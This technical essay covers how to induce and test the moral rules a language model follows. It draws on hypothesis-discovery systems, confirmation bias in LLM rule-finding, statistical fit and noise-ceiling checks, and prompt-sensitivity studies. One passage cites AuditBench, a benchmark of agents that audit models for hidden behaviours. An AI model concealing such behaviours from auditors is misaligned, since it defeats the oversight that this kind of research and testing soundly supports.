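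An investigator could copy the procedure by giving all the verdicts so far, in each round, to a language model that has not seen the earlier candidates and having it write new ones. A bad early guess would then affect later rounds only through the cases it led the investigator to choose. Training was the slowest part of ATLAS, but producing a new set of written rules takes only a few prompts.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) generates new hypotheses in each round but keeps a memory of the old ones. A small language model proposes many hypotheses, which the program groups into families, and sampling continues until it no longer changes the mix of families. A larger model then picks a main hypothesis and some alternatives, and suggests where to look for differences between them. The system chooses experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results until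 confidence in the main hypothesis is high, then chooses experiments that make that hypothesis more precise.

The researchers tested the importance of each component by removing them one at a time. Memory was crucial for enzyme reactions. For physics problems with deliberately altered laws, the variety of proposals and the check on confidence mattered more, because without them the language model reverted to textbook physics. A language model proposing moral rules might similarly revert to familiar ethics when the model being examined follows an odd rule.

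On the altered physics laws, the full system found the correct formula 67.6% of the time, compared with about 24% for the best alternatives. One of those alternatives, a program that searches for equations, made accurate predictions 74.5% of the time, so it often predicted accurately with the wrong formula. The system's advantage was much smaller on enzyme reactions, at 35.1% against 31.6%. The strongest alternatives needed roughly two to five times as many experiments to match the system.

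The system calculates confidence by resampling. It draws many datasets at random from its data, refits the hypothesis to each, and checks how well the results agree. This guards against conclusions that depend on one or two observations, but it can't reveal a kind of case that is missing from the data. There are 27 ways to draw three verdicts, with repetition, from the investigator's three opening tests. R2 is the sole best candidate in 25 of them and ties for best in the other two. The system would probably treat R2 as settled and choose tests to refine it, even though none of the opening tests included a lie that benefits the speaker's side.

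Nobody tested any of these three systems on moral verdicts. The evaluation of Murphy came closest, because its set of simulated scientific problems includes predicting a language model's choices in Moral Machine dilemmas. But that problem was excluded because it concerns the model's implicit preferences rather than a mechanism. The successes also depended on good descriptions of the experiments. In the enzyme tasks, each system was given all seven quantities it could vary and had to find out which mattered and how they combined, whereas an investigator who has overlooked B is missing one of the quantities.

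### Tests that cannot prove the rule wrong

In many versions of the loop, a language model also chooses the new cases. Psychologists have long studied how people choose cases to test a rule, using a game that Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to work out the rule. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and try triples like 8, 10, 12. These triples fit both that guess and the actual rule, which is any three numbers in increasing order. Only a triple that breaks the player's guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is too narrow.

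In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play 80 games of this kind with various hidden rules. On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether it fitted the hidden rule. In all 11 configurations, most of the proposed triples obeyed the model's current guess, and only 12% to 42% broke it. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and configurations that proposed more triples that broke their guess tended to succeed more often.

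They then tried two instructions that help people. One is to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other is to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't.

| Average success | No extra instruction | Opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six configurations that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

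Asking for opposites is therefore the safer choice. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on examples of the better behaviour, and the improvement carried over to a different discovery game and to correcting mistakes in mathematics. But seeking confirmation can't fully explain failure, because letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering raised its success rate from 33% to 41% even though it then proposed fewer triples that broke its guess.

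Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, replaced the numbers with words, which makes the game more like a search for moral rules. For example, the player sees three vertebrates and has to discover that the hidden category is "animal". GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of 100 such games, the most of the 12 models. Only 27% of its tests were positive, meaning that it expected them to fit its current guess. For models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best of these models won 41% of its games. After the researchers allowed for differences between models, the odds of winning were about a sixtieth as high in games with only positive tests as in games with no positive tests.

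Both groups designed their games so that players would usually start with a guess that was too narrow, which makes positive tests nearly useless. Bertolazzi and colleagues stress that this is a special case. If a guess is too broad, only a positive test can refute it. For the lies, a positive test is one that the candidate permits, and the two situations look like this:

| Candidate | Compared with "permitted if H and not B" | Lies that can refute it |
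|---|---|---|
| Permitted if H, C and not B | Too narrow | Type 5, which it forbids |
| R2: permitted if H | Too broad | Types 6 and 8, which it permits |
| R3: permitted if C | Too broad in some ways, too narrow in others | Types 3, 4 and 8, which it permits, and type 5, which it forbids |

An investigator who tries to challenge R2 by testing only lies it forbids will never find the mistake. The investigator can't know in advance whether a rule is too narrow or too broad, so each round should include both lies it permits and lies it forbids. The instruction to reverse one property works in either case. For example, the investigator can take the case of the shopkeeper who misleads an armed man to save a stranger and make the stranger a business partner. This changes the lie from type 5 to type 6, and R2 fails.

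Choosing cases by expected information gain avoids the language model's tendency to pick confirming cases, but it gives no weight to cases on which all the candidates agree. Asking for some reversals is therefore worthwhile even if a program chooses the other tests.

An agent may also fail to act on a good hypothesis. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate language models for hidden behaviours, found that tools that surface correct hypotheses don't always help, because the agents don't always use them well. It is therefore risky to end step 1 with a list of suggested rules and let an agent decide which ones deserve attention. Scoring every suggestion automatically, as Murphy's system does, at least ensures that a correct rule gets a fair test.

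### Exceptions that fit only the old cases

Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 first proposed the rule "Remove the value 2 from the input list." After being shown its mistakes, it revised the rule to remove 6 if the list contains one and otherwise remove 2. The revision handles an awkward example but is no closer to a general rule. A proposer of moral rules can add the same kind of exception by writing "permitted if H, except when a campaign worker lies to a mob".

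In a sample of 40 verdicts, five of each type, from a model that departs from its rule one time in ten, R2 gets about 12 wrong. Nine of these are lies of types 6 and 8, and the other three are cases where the model departed from its rule. If, for each mistake, a proposer adds an exception that covers only that story, the resulting rule will fit all 40 verdicts but will still be right on only about 70% of new cases, the same as R2.

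A penalty for length is meant to prevent this. One version of the BIC for verdicts, where lower scores are better, allows for a 10% error rate. It adds $2\ln 9 \approx 4.4$ points for each mistake and $\ln N$ for each condition in the rule, which is 3.7 points for 40 verdicts. Adding "unless B" to R2 corrects nine mistakes and creates one, which lowers the score by about 35 points, while the extra condition raises it by 3.7.

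An exception for a single story saves 4.4 points and adds a penalty of 3.7, so it still improves the total. If nobody has proposed B, R2 with its 12 exceptions scores better than plain R2. The penalty exceeds the saving only when there are more than 81 verdicts. Murphy uses a heavier penalty in some experiments, multiplying each model's weight by $e^{-2}$ for every constant. That would add 4 points per condition here, and the single-story exceptions would no longer be worth including.

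Even then, a penalty for complexity may let unnecessary terms through. For one enzyme reaction, Murphy's system found the correct law but multiplied it by three factors that didn't belong. The predictions were accurate enough to pass, so a reader could not have told from the score which parts of the formula to believe.

Testing rules on fresh cases is a more direct safeguard. A proposer can write a rule to fit verdicts it has seen, so only unseen verdicts count as evidence for the rule. Murphy ran LLM-AutoSciLab for comparison and found that its final step judged some elaborate formulas by their fit to the training data and other formulas by their fit to held-out data. With only ten measurements, this step chose the elaborate formulas, which predicted very badly. Judging all the formulas on the same held-out data cut the error to about a ninth.

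Held-out cases also become a weaker test as more candidates are scored on them. Suppose 30 candidates each have a true fidelity of 75% and make their mistakes independently. If all of them are scored on the same 20 held-out verdicts, there is a 94% chance that at least one scores 90% or more. That candidate has only a 9% chance of doing so again on 20 new verdicts. The investigator should therefore use each held-out batch for one decision, then give it to the proposer and collect another. Collecting new batches would be expensive with human subjects, but a language model can supply 20 more verdicts in a minute.

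New cases can also show whether a doubtful exception is real. The proposer might suggest "unless the hearer is a child" because of a single rejected lie. A heavy penalty for length would remove this exception even if it were real, so the investigator can instead write ten more lies to children that R2 permits and that don't benefit the speaker's side. If the model rejects nearly all of them, the exception should be kept, but if it permits nearly all of them, the first rejection was a stray answer or had another cause. The rule's fidelity should still be measured on an audit sample that excludes these ten verdicts, because the investigator picked the cases and lies to children may be rare in the cases of interest.

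## Checking whether any candidate rule fits

After measuring each candidate's fidelity on new verdicts, the investigator has to decide whether the highest fidelity is high enough. That depends on the candidate's absolute fit, which is how well it predicts the verdicts. Bayesian weights measure only relative fit, or how well a candidate predicts the verdicts compared with the other candidates, so a poor candidate can get a high weight if the others are worse.

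Suppose the investigator writes five scenarios for each of the eight types of lie, and all 40 of the model's verdicts follow its rule, "permitted if H and not B". R1 ("never permitted") and R2 ("permitted if H") each get 10 wrong, and R3 ("permitted if C") gets 20 wrong. On relative fit, R1 and R2 share first place. To judge absolute fit, the investigator can work out how often a true rule would do as badly. If the model may depart from its rule with probability $\epsilon$, the chance of $k$ or more failures in $n$ cases is

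$$P(K \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,\epsilon^{j}(1-\epsilon)^{n-j}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $n = 40$ and $k = 10$, this probability is about 0.005, so a true rule would fail this often only about one time in 200.

The chance of mistakenly rejecting every candidate is also at most 0.5%, however long the list is, because the investigator would have to reject the true rule along with the others. But a longer list makes it more likely that a wrong rule passes by luck.

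### Failures on an audit sample

The 40 cases can substitute for an audit sample only if all eight types are equally common in the domain of interest. In that case, R2's failure rate is probably near 25%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 12.7% to 41.2%. If the true rate were 12.7%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 10 or more failures in 40 cases. If it were 41.2%, there would be a 2.5% chance of 10 or fewer.

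When $n$ random cases produce no failures at all, the upper limit on the failure rate at confidence level $1-\alpha$ is

$$p_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/n},$$

which is roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 60 random cases without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes how researchers use this "rule of 3" to limit the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more flexible formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit after 60 cases is 7.4%.

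The drug safety article adds that the rule also applies to subgroups, though the result there is less reassuring. If a candidate is right on all five lies of type 6, its failure rate on that type could still be as high as 45%.

A random sample can easily miss a rare exception. If only 2% of lies both prevent serious harm and benefit the speaker's side, there is a 30% chance that 60 random cases include none of them, and R2 would then match every verdict. Stray verdicts can also make the true rule appear to fail. If the model departs from its rule one time in ten, the true rule has only a 0.2% chance of matching all 60 verdicts, so the investigator should count a failure only when a rule contradicts the model's majority answer on a case.

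### Simulating verdicts from the rule

In a posterior predictive check, the investigator fits a candidate to the verdicts, uses it to simulate many new sets of verdicts, and sees whether the real set would look out of place among them. The result is

$$p = P\big(T(D^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(D) \mid D\big),$$

where $D$ is the real set, $D^{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated one, and $T$ is any quantity that might reveal a misfit, such as the number of failures. A very small $p$ is a warning.

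With the error rate fixed at 10%, the proportion of simulated sets with 10 or more failures is again 0.005 for R2. If the investigator instead estimates the error rate from the same 40 verdicts, treating all rates as equally likely beforehand, the estimate centres on 26% and the proportion rises to 0.58. R2 then appears to fit, because its failures have raised the error rate used in the simulation.

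Using data twice in this way is called "double dipping" in neuroscience and "data snooping" in finance (Einsiedler, 2026, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*). George Box's 1980 version of the check avoids this reuse by simulating from what the investigator believed before seeing the data.

A better choice of $T$ also helps. R2 is wrong on all five lies of type 6 and all five of type 8. If $T$ is the number of types on which the rule is wrong every time, only about 0.04% of the simulated sets have a $T$ of two or more, even with the generous error rate. A higher error rate can account for any number of failures, but it spreads them over all eight types. The check can reveal only the kinds of misfit that $T$ measures, so the investigator has to guess what might be wrong when choosing $T$.

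### Comparing the rule's errors with the model's inconsistency

Repeating each case removes the need to assume an error rate. Suppose the model does depart from its rule one time in ten, and the investigator asks about each of $c$ cases $r$ times. Write $y_{ij}$ for the $j$th verdict on case $i$ (1 for "permissible", 0 for "impermissible"), $\bar y_i$ for the average on that case, and $g_i$ for the probability of "permissible" under the candidate rule. Then

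$$\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-g_i)^2 = \underbrace{r\sum_i(\bar y_i-g_i)^2}_{\text{lack of fit}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2}_{\text{inconsistency}}.$$

No rule can reduce the second term, because it comes from the model's contradicting itself on identical cases. The lack-of-fit test compares the two terms after dividing each by the number of independent differences it contains:

$$F = \frac{r\sum_i(\bar y_i-g_i)^2 \,/\, c}{\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_i)^2 \,/\, c(r-1)}.$$

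If the rule is right, both parts estimate the same noise and $F$ is close to 1. With 40 cases, five answers to each, and predictions of 0.9 or 0.1, the true rule gives an $F$ of about 1 and R2 gives about 10. Standard tables for $F$ assume normally distributed noise, so simulating how large $F$ gets when the rule is true is safer for yes-or-no verdicts.

The repeated cases must be identical word for word. An investigator who has never thought of B might treat a lie of type 5 and a lie of type 6 as two versions of one case, since both prevent serious harm without the hearer's consent. The model's opposite verdicts on them would then count as inconsistency, and R2 would pass. The test also can't be applied to a model that never contradicts itself, because the denominator is zero. For such a model, a single failure refutes a rule.

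### The gap to the noise ceiling

The same repeated answers show how high fidelity could go. If the model answers "permissible" on case $i$ with probability $p_i$, the best any rule can do is to predict the likelier answer, which is wrong with probability $\min(p_i, 1-p_i)$. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, calls this the self-consistency error. Averaging it over $m$ cases gives the noise ceiling:

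$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min(p_i,\,1-p_i).$$

A model that departs from its rule one time in ten has a fidelity ceiling of 90%. R2's fidelity on its verdicts is 70%, so a better rule could improve on R2 by up to 20 points.

Two answers from this model to the same case match only 82% of the time, because either one may differ from its usual answer. A good rule can predict the model's next answer better than its previous answer does, so the model's agreement with itself is not an upper limit on a rule's accuracy.

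Too few repeats make the ceiling look higher than it is. If a model is evenly split on a case, its self-consistency error is 50%. But with three answers, at most one can be in the minority, so the estimate averages only 25%. With five answers it averages 31%. The investigator might then search for a better rule when none could exist. For a fixed number of queries $B$, Nowak derives an upper bound on the estimate's expected squared error, which is smallest with $\sqrt{\pi B/8}$ cases and $\sqrt{8B/\pi}$ repeats of each. For 1,000 queries, that is about 20 cases with 50 repeats each. The bound allows for the worst case, an evenly split model, so a model that rarely changes its answer should need fewer repeats, leaving more queries for new cases.

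*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) applies a noise ceiling to predictions of how language models will behave. For each model and evaluation, it uses simulation to estimate how strongly a perfect predictor would correlate with the measured behaviour. It reports scores as a share of that ceiling and drops evaluations where the behaviour is too noisy or too uniform to rank. Most of the initial positive correlations failed at least one control.

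Like fidelity itself, the gap is an average, so it can be small even if a rule misses every case of a rare exception.

### Looking for clusters among the failures

In the original 40 verdicts, all ten of R2's failures are on lies that have both H and B. There are only ten such lies in the sample. If ten failures fell at random among the 40 cases, the chance that they would land on exactly those ten is

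$$\binom{40}{10}^{-1} = \frac{1}{847{,}660{,}528}.$$

The investigator noticed this group only after seeing the failures, so the calculation has to allow for other groups that would have been just as striking. Three yes-or-no features define 26 groups, if each feature may be required, excluded or ignored. Multiplying by 26 still leaves a chance of about one in 33 million. The total number of failures was unlikely under a 10% error rate and could be explained by a higher one, but no single error rate can explain why all the failures fall in this group.

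The investigator could see some of the pattern even without having labelled B. All ten failures are among the 20 lies that prevent serious harm. This would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, after allowing for the eight groups that H and C define, so the investigator would know which lies to reread.

When nobody has labelled the cases, a program can search their text for patterns in a rule's failures. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of how physicists detect wrong models, describes a test in which a classifier learns to tell real data from data that the model generates. If the classifier does better than chance, the model is wrong somewhere. An investigator could similarly train a classifier to predict which cases a rule will get wrong, and check it on new cases. Success would show that the failures follow a pattern, but not how serious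 they are, because a classifier can exploit very small differences. A search for clusters of failures will also miss an exception that appears only once or twice in the sample.

### A robot that estimates its own confusion

Robotics researchers have built an absolute test into the learning process. When someone pushes a robot arm during a task, the robot can treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a woman pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no hypothesis about distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height above the table, so the robot wrongly learns to stay closer to the table.

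In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the robot estimates how well each hypothesis explains the person's behaviour. Each hypothesis $\theta$ assigns a cost $C_\theta(x)$ to every path $x$ that the arm could take, and the person is assumed to prefer cheaper paths:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}.$$

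If $\beta$ is large, the person almost always picks a path that scores well under $\theta$, and if $\beta$ is 0, the choice does not depend on $\theta$. Earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance. Here the robot infers $\beta$ together with $\theta$, and if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$, the robot concludes that none of its hypotheses fits. It can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

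Twelve people demonstrated how to carry a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right hypothesis with a high $\beta$. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no hypothesis covered, $\beta$ was low throughout. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot confidently but wrongly inferred that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

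Another 12 people then corrected the robot while it worked. This version learned less from corrections that its hypotheses couldn't explain. It ended up closer to the desired behaviour than a robot with a fixed $\beta$ on tasks where the hypotheses didn't cover the correction (p = 0.001), and there was no significant difference on tasks where they did. Participants also reported that the new version learned fewer unintended lessons, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

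For a rule that allows an error rate $\epsilon$, $\beta$ is equivalent to $\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. On the 40 verdicts, the best-fitting value is 1.1 for R1 and R2, and 0 for R3. A model that departs from its rule one time in ten would have a value of 2.2. R2's low value is evidence of its misfit only if repeated answers show that the model is more consistent than a value of 1.1 implies.

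Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low $\beta$ may also mean the assumed form of the noise is wrong. They consider flexible hypothesis sets a more fundamental problem, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single input. Only plentiful and varied input can show that no one hypothesis explains all of it.

### Rejecting every candidate

Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025) treat the same problem in general terms in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*. To detect that the true model is not among the known ones, a learner must use the data to reject every known model, which they call exhaustive falsification. For a finite list of models and data from a stable process, they derive how many observations this takes on average.

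Their test compares the observed frequencies $\Xi$ with those that a known model $M$ predicts, and rejects the model if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\Xi \,\|\, M) > -\log_2 q,$$

where $q$ is a level of certainty that the investigator chooses. R2 predicts 10% failures and has 25%, a divergence of 0.133 bits. At $q = 0.95$ the limit is 0.074 bits and R2 fails, but at $q = 0.90$ the limit is 0.152 bits and R2 passes. Prijatelj and colleagues say openly that this choice is subjective. They also recommend waiting until there are enough observations, since the divergence would be the same after one failure in four cases as after ten in 40.

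A rule can also fail the check because the data fit it too well. With the same 10% error allowance, the true rule matches all 40 verdicts, but its divergence is 0.152 bits, so it also fails at $q = 0.95$. Its condition is right, but the allowance is too large for a model that made no errors.

### Rules that could fit anything

A candidate can pass every test so far because it is flexible enough to fit almost any verdicts. Economists have developed a pair of measures for this. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that predicting 55% of stock movements correctly would be a striking success, while predicting 55% of the Earth's movements would be a dismal failure. They define a theory's completeness as

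$$\kappa = \frac{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{theory}}}{e_{\text{naive}} - e_{\text{best}}},$$

where each $e$ is an expected error on new data. The naive prediction might be a coin toss. For the best achievable prediction, they use a table that looks up the most accurate answer for each combination of features. This requires many observations of each combination.

Completeness depends on which features the table contains. For the model that departs from its rule one time in ten, the naive prediction, a coin toss, has an error of 50%, and R2 has an error of 30%. A table with H, C and B has an error of 10%, so R2 is $(50-30)/(50-10) = 50\%$ complete. A table with only H and C also has an error of 30%, which makes R2 100% complete. An investigator who had overlooked B would conclude that R2 could not be improved, unless repeated queries had shown that the ceiling on accuracy was 90%.

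Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, add a measure of how much a theory rules out. They generate random data sets $f$, fit the theory to each, and compare its error with that of the naive prediction:

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \mathbb{E}_f\!\left[\frac{d(\text{theory}, f)}{d(\text{naive}, f)}\right].$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the predictions and the data. A theory that can fit everything scores 0. The researchers applied both measures to cumulative prospect theory, using the sums of money that people considered equal in value to various gambles. They only allowed random data consistent with basic good sense, such as a preference for more money over less.

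| Parameters that can vary | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money, and both parameters for probabilities | 95% | 0.29 |
| Both parameters for probabilities | 91% | 0.49 |
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

The full theory is almost complete, but it also achieves 71% of the possible improvement on random data. Much of its success therefore comes from flexibility, even though it has only three parameters. Fixing the value of money lowers completeness by four points and makes the theory much more restrictive.

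The best of the sixteen rules in H and C matches the model's verdicts on six of the eight types of lie, or 75%. If coin tosses decided the verdicts, the best of the sixteen would also match six on average, so this result is no evidence that the rules have captured anything about the model.

With written rules, an investigator can shuffle the verdicts among the cases and rerun the whole procedure, including the proposer and the executor. If the new rule fits the shuffled verdicts about as well as the original rule fitted the real ones, the original fit came from the procedure. This test would expose a rule that is just a list of exceptions for individual stories. It should also expose a phrase such as "unless it wrongs someone", if the executor interprets it to suit each case.

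Another precaution is to specify the rule fully before collecting the verdicts that will test it. Einsiedler did this for theories of choice by drawing their parameters from a range that earlier studies had found plausible, instead of fitting them. Cumulative prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. A third theory, disappointment aversion, kept only 3%, so nearly all its apparent success had come from fitting.

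### Thresholds and repeated looks

A significance test checks whether a rule is exactly right, and few rules are. With enough cases, the test will reject a rule that is wrong only half a percent of the time. An investigator can instead decide beforehand what failure rate to tolerate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make automated decisions, compares a promised limit on errors with the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate. It counts the promise as kept if the whole interval is within the limit, broken if the whole interval is above it, and undetermined otherwise.

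With a limit of 10%, the promise is broken because R2's whole interval, 12.7% to 41.2%, is above the limit. A rule that fails in 2 of 40 cases has an interval that extends up to 16.9%, so the result is undetermined. If it fails in 10 of 200 cases, the failure rate is still 5%, but the interval ends at 9.0%, so the promise is kept. For a model that gives stray verdicts, the limit should apply to failures on majority answers, because otherwise every rule may exceed it.

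These intervals assume that the investigator fixes the number of cases in advance. In practice, people check the results as they come in and stop when they like them. If a standard test of an average has a 5% chance of a false alarm, running it at ten evenly spaced points during data collection raises that chance to about 19%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with a method based on betting. In a simplified version, the investigator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the failure rate is below 5%. Each case multiplies the money by

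$$1+\lambda(0.05 - X),$$

where $X$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the stake, between 0 and 1. If the failure rate is really 5% or more, the bets don't gain money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. At the full stake, 62 cases without a failure are enough. A test with a fixed number of cases would need 59, so the freedom to look after every case costs only three more. But a single failure at the full stake destroys 95% of the money, so Li and colleagues average over all possible stakes.

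The quantity of interest is the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure, which falls as testing goes on. Alan Turing and I. J. Good's classic estimate of this chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If 60 audit cases produce three failures, each of a different kind, the next case has about a 5% chance of revealing another kind. R2's ten failures are all of one kind, so the estimate is zero, and the investigator can concentrate on explaining that kind. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the betting method gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing estimate with a simple correction for checking the results repeatedly. Someone still has to judge whether two failures are of the same kind.

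### Using several tests together

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues argue that no single test is enough, because a wrong model can pass one test and fail another. They recommend combining tests that are sensitive to different faults, including measures of fit and splits of the data along meaningful lines. For example, cosmologists fit a model to light from the early universe and use it to predict what they will see in the later universe. An investigator could similarly develop a rule on lies between friends and test it on lies in business, which is a harder test than a random selection of the same lies.

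More tests also mean more false alarms. If the investigator runs six tests, each with a 5% chance of rejecting a true rule, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 30%. A limit of 0.8% for each test keeps the total below 5%, and R2's 0.5% would still count as a failure. Particle physicists use a far stricter limit, about three in ten million, because results that looked very strong have disappeared before. In 2003, the claimed discovery of a new particle, the pentaquark, reached odds of several hundred thousand to one and then failed to replicate. An investigator of verdicts can use a looser standard, since a false alarm leads only to a few more queries.

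Physicists also hide the final result from themselves until they have finished adjusting the analysis, so that they can't stop when they get the answer they hoped for. Someone inducing a moral rule could similarly leave a last batch of verdicts unread until the rule and the limits are final.

The review also recommends closure tests, in which researchers test their methods on artificial data from a known source. The investigator can generate verdicts from "permitted if H and not B", add 10% stray answers, and see how often each test rejects R2. Suppose a rule fails the simplest test if it gets 8 or more of 40 random cases wrong. When all eight types are equally common, this test rejects the true rule 4% of the time and R2 94% of the time. When only 2% of lies have both H and B, it rejects R2 9% of the time.

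## Working out why no candidate fits

When the checks reject every candidate, a few quick tests can show why. Asking the proposer for more candidates won't help if the vocabulary contains only H and C, because every new rule will fail as the old ones did. It also won't help if the model answers at random, because no rule will fit.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
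| The model is unstable | Repeat the identical case | The answers differ |
| The wording affects the verdict | Paraphrase the case | Each wording gets a steady answer, but the answers differ between wordings |
| A consideration is missing | Change one detail at a time | A detail outside the vocabulary changes the verdict |
| The candidates combine features wrongly | Vary two features together, in all four combinations | One feature's effect depends on the other in a way the candidates can't express |
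| The model follows different rules in different contexts | Fit a rule to each context | Separate rules predict new cases better than a single rule does |
| No short rule exists | Allow longer and longer rules | Fidelity on new cases keeps rising slowly |

The order of the tests matters because each relies on the ones above it. If a model sometimes contradicts itself, an investigator who changes a detail and asks only once will mistake many irrelevant details for relevant ones. Taking the majority of five answers before and after each change prevents most of these mistakes. It also helps to run the same list of principles through a second executor first, because the original executor may be combining them wrongly.

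### A missing consideration that looks like noise

Suppose the investigator has 40 lies, five of each type, and has labelled each one for H and C but has never thought of B. The model follows the rule "permitted if H and not B" without error.

| H | C | Lies | Permitted | Most that any rule in H and C can get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| no | yes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| yes | no | 10 | 5 | 5 |
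| yes | yes | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A rule that uses only H and C must give the same verdict to every lie in a row, so the best such rule gets 30 of the 40 verdicts right, or 75%. The verdicts in the last two rows look like coin tosses, so the investigator might conclude that the model answers at random when a lie prevents serious harm, and stop investigating.

Write $a_i$ for the probability that the model permits lie $i$, and $\bar a$ for the average over the $m$ lies in a row. The variance of the verdicts in that row has two parts:

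$$\bar a(1-\bar a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i a_i(1-a_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2.$$

The first part comes from inconsistent verdicts on identical cases, and the second from differences between lies that the table groups together. The total is 0.25 in each of the last two rows. If the model tossed a coin for every lie, the two parts would be 0.25 and 0. For the actual model they are 0 and 0.25, and for one that departs from its rule one time in ten they are 0.09 and 0.16. With one verdict per lie, the investigator can estimate only the total.

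Repeating the cases separates the two parts. If the investigator asks about each of the 20 lies in the last two rows five times, the model gives five identical answers on all 20. A model that answered by coin toss would do that on only one or two of them, and a model with 10% stray answers would do it on about 12. Steady verdicts that the table can't predict mean that the lies in a row differ in some way the investigator hasn't labelled.

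If a single yes-or-no feature explains the last two rows, it must separate the permitted lies from the rejected ones, so about half the lies in each row must have it. A detail that occurs in only one lie out of ten can't be the whole explanation.

To find the feature, the investigator can take a permitted lie and a rejected one from the same row and turn the first into the second, one detail at a time. In the permitted lie, a shopkeeper sends an armed man the wrong way to save a stranger. In the rejected one, a campaign worker lies to a mob to protect fellow campaigners. The model still permits the lie if the armed man becomes a mob, if the stranger becomes several strangers, or if the shopkeeper becomes a campaign worker. It rejects the lie only when the strangers become the liar's colleagues. If the stories differ in many details, it is faster to change half of them at once, then half of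 those that could still matter, and so on. If only one of 16 details matters, four tests will find it.

### Verdicts that move with irrelevant matter

A detail that changes the verdict may have no moral importance, so paraphrasing comes before the search for a missing consideration. Light edits are not enough of a test. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial changes to everyday conflicts, such as altering the weather, 7.5% of verdicts changed, close to the 8.3% of cases on which the models contradicted themselves over three identical runs. GPT-4.1 was more sensitive to trivial edits than these averages suggest, since it changed 7.3% of its verdicts after them but contradicted itself on only 3.9% of cases. In 37.9% of the conflicts, the verdict stayed the same after the trivial edits but changed when the conflict was retold from another point of view.

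How the models were asked mattered as much. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in a sample of 100 conflicts. Models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of responses under the standard prompt, but in only 9% when they were not instructed to judge. A rule induced from verdicts in one format may therefore describe the model's behaviour only in that format.

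In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to moral cases. They borrowed the idea from psychology experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, each set split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One unpleasant text describes a foul-smelling drunk who grabs your sleeve at a train station. They put each text before a moral choice, joined by the word "Later". The table shows the average probability that a model chose the action that follows common moral rules, in 687 cases with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run.

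| Model | No added text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's 30-point fall was the largest effect, but neutral text alone accounted for about 20 of those points, so most of the fall came from adding text rather than from the text's mood. Qwen's 12-point fall came entirely from the unpleasant texts. GPT-4.1, the only large model of the four, fell by one point. Images had weaker effects than texts on the two models given both.

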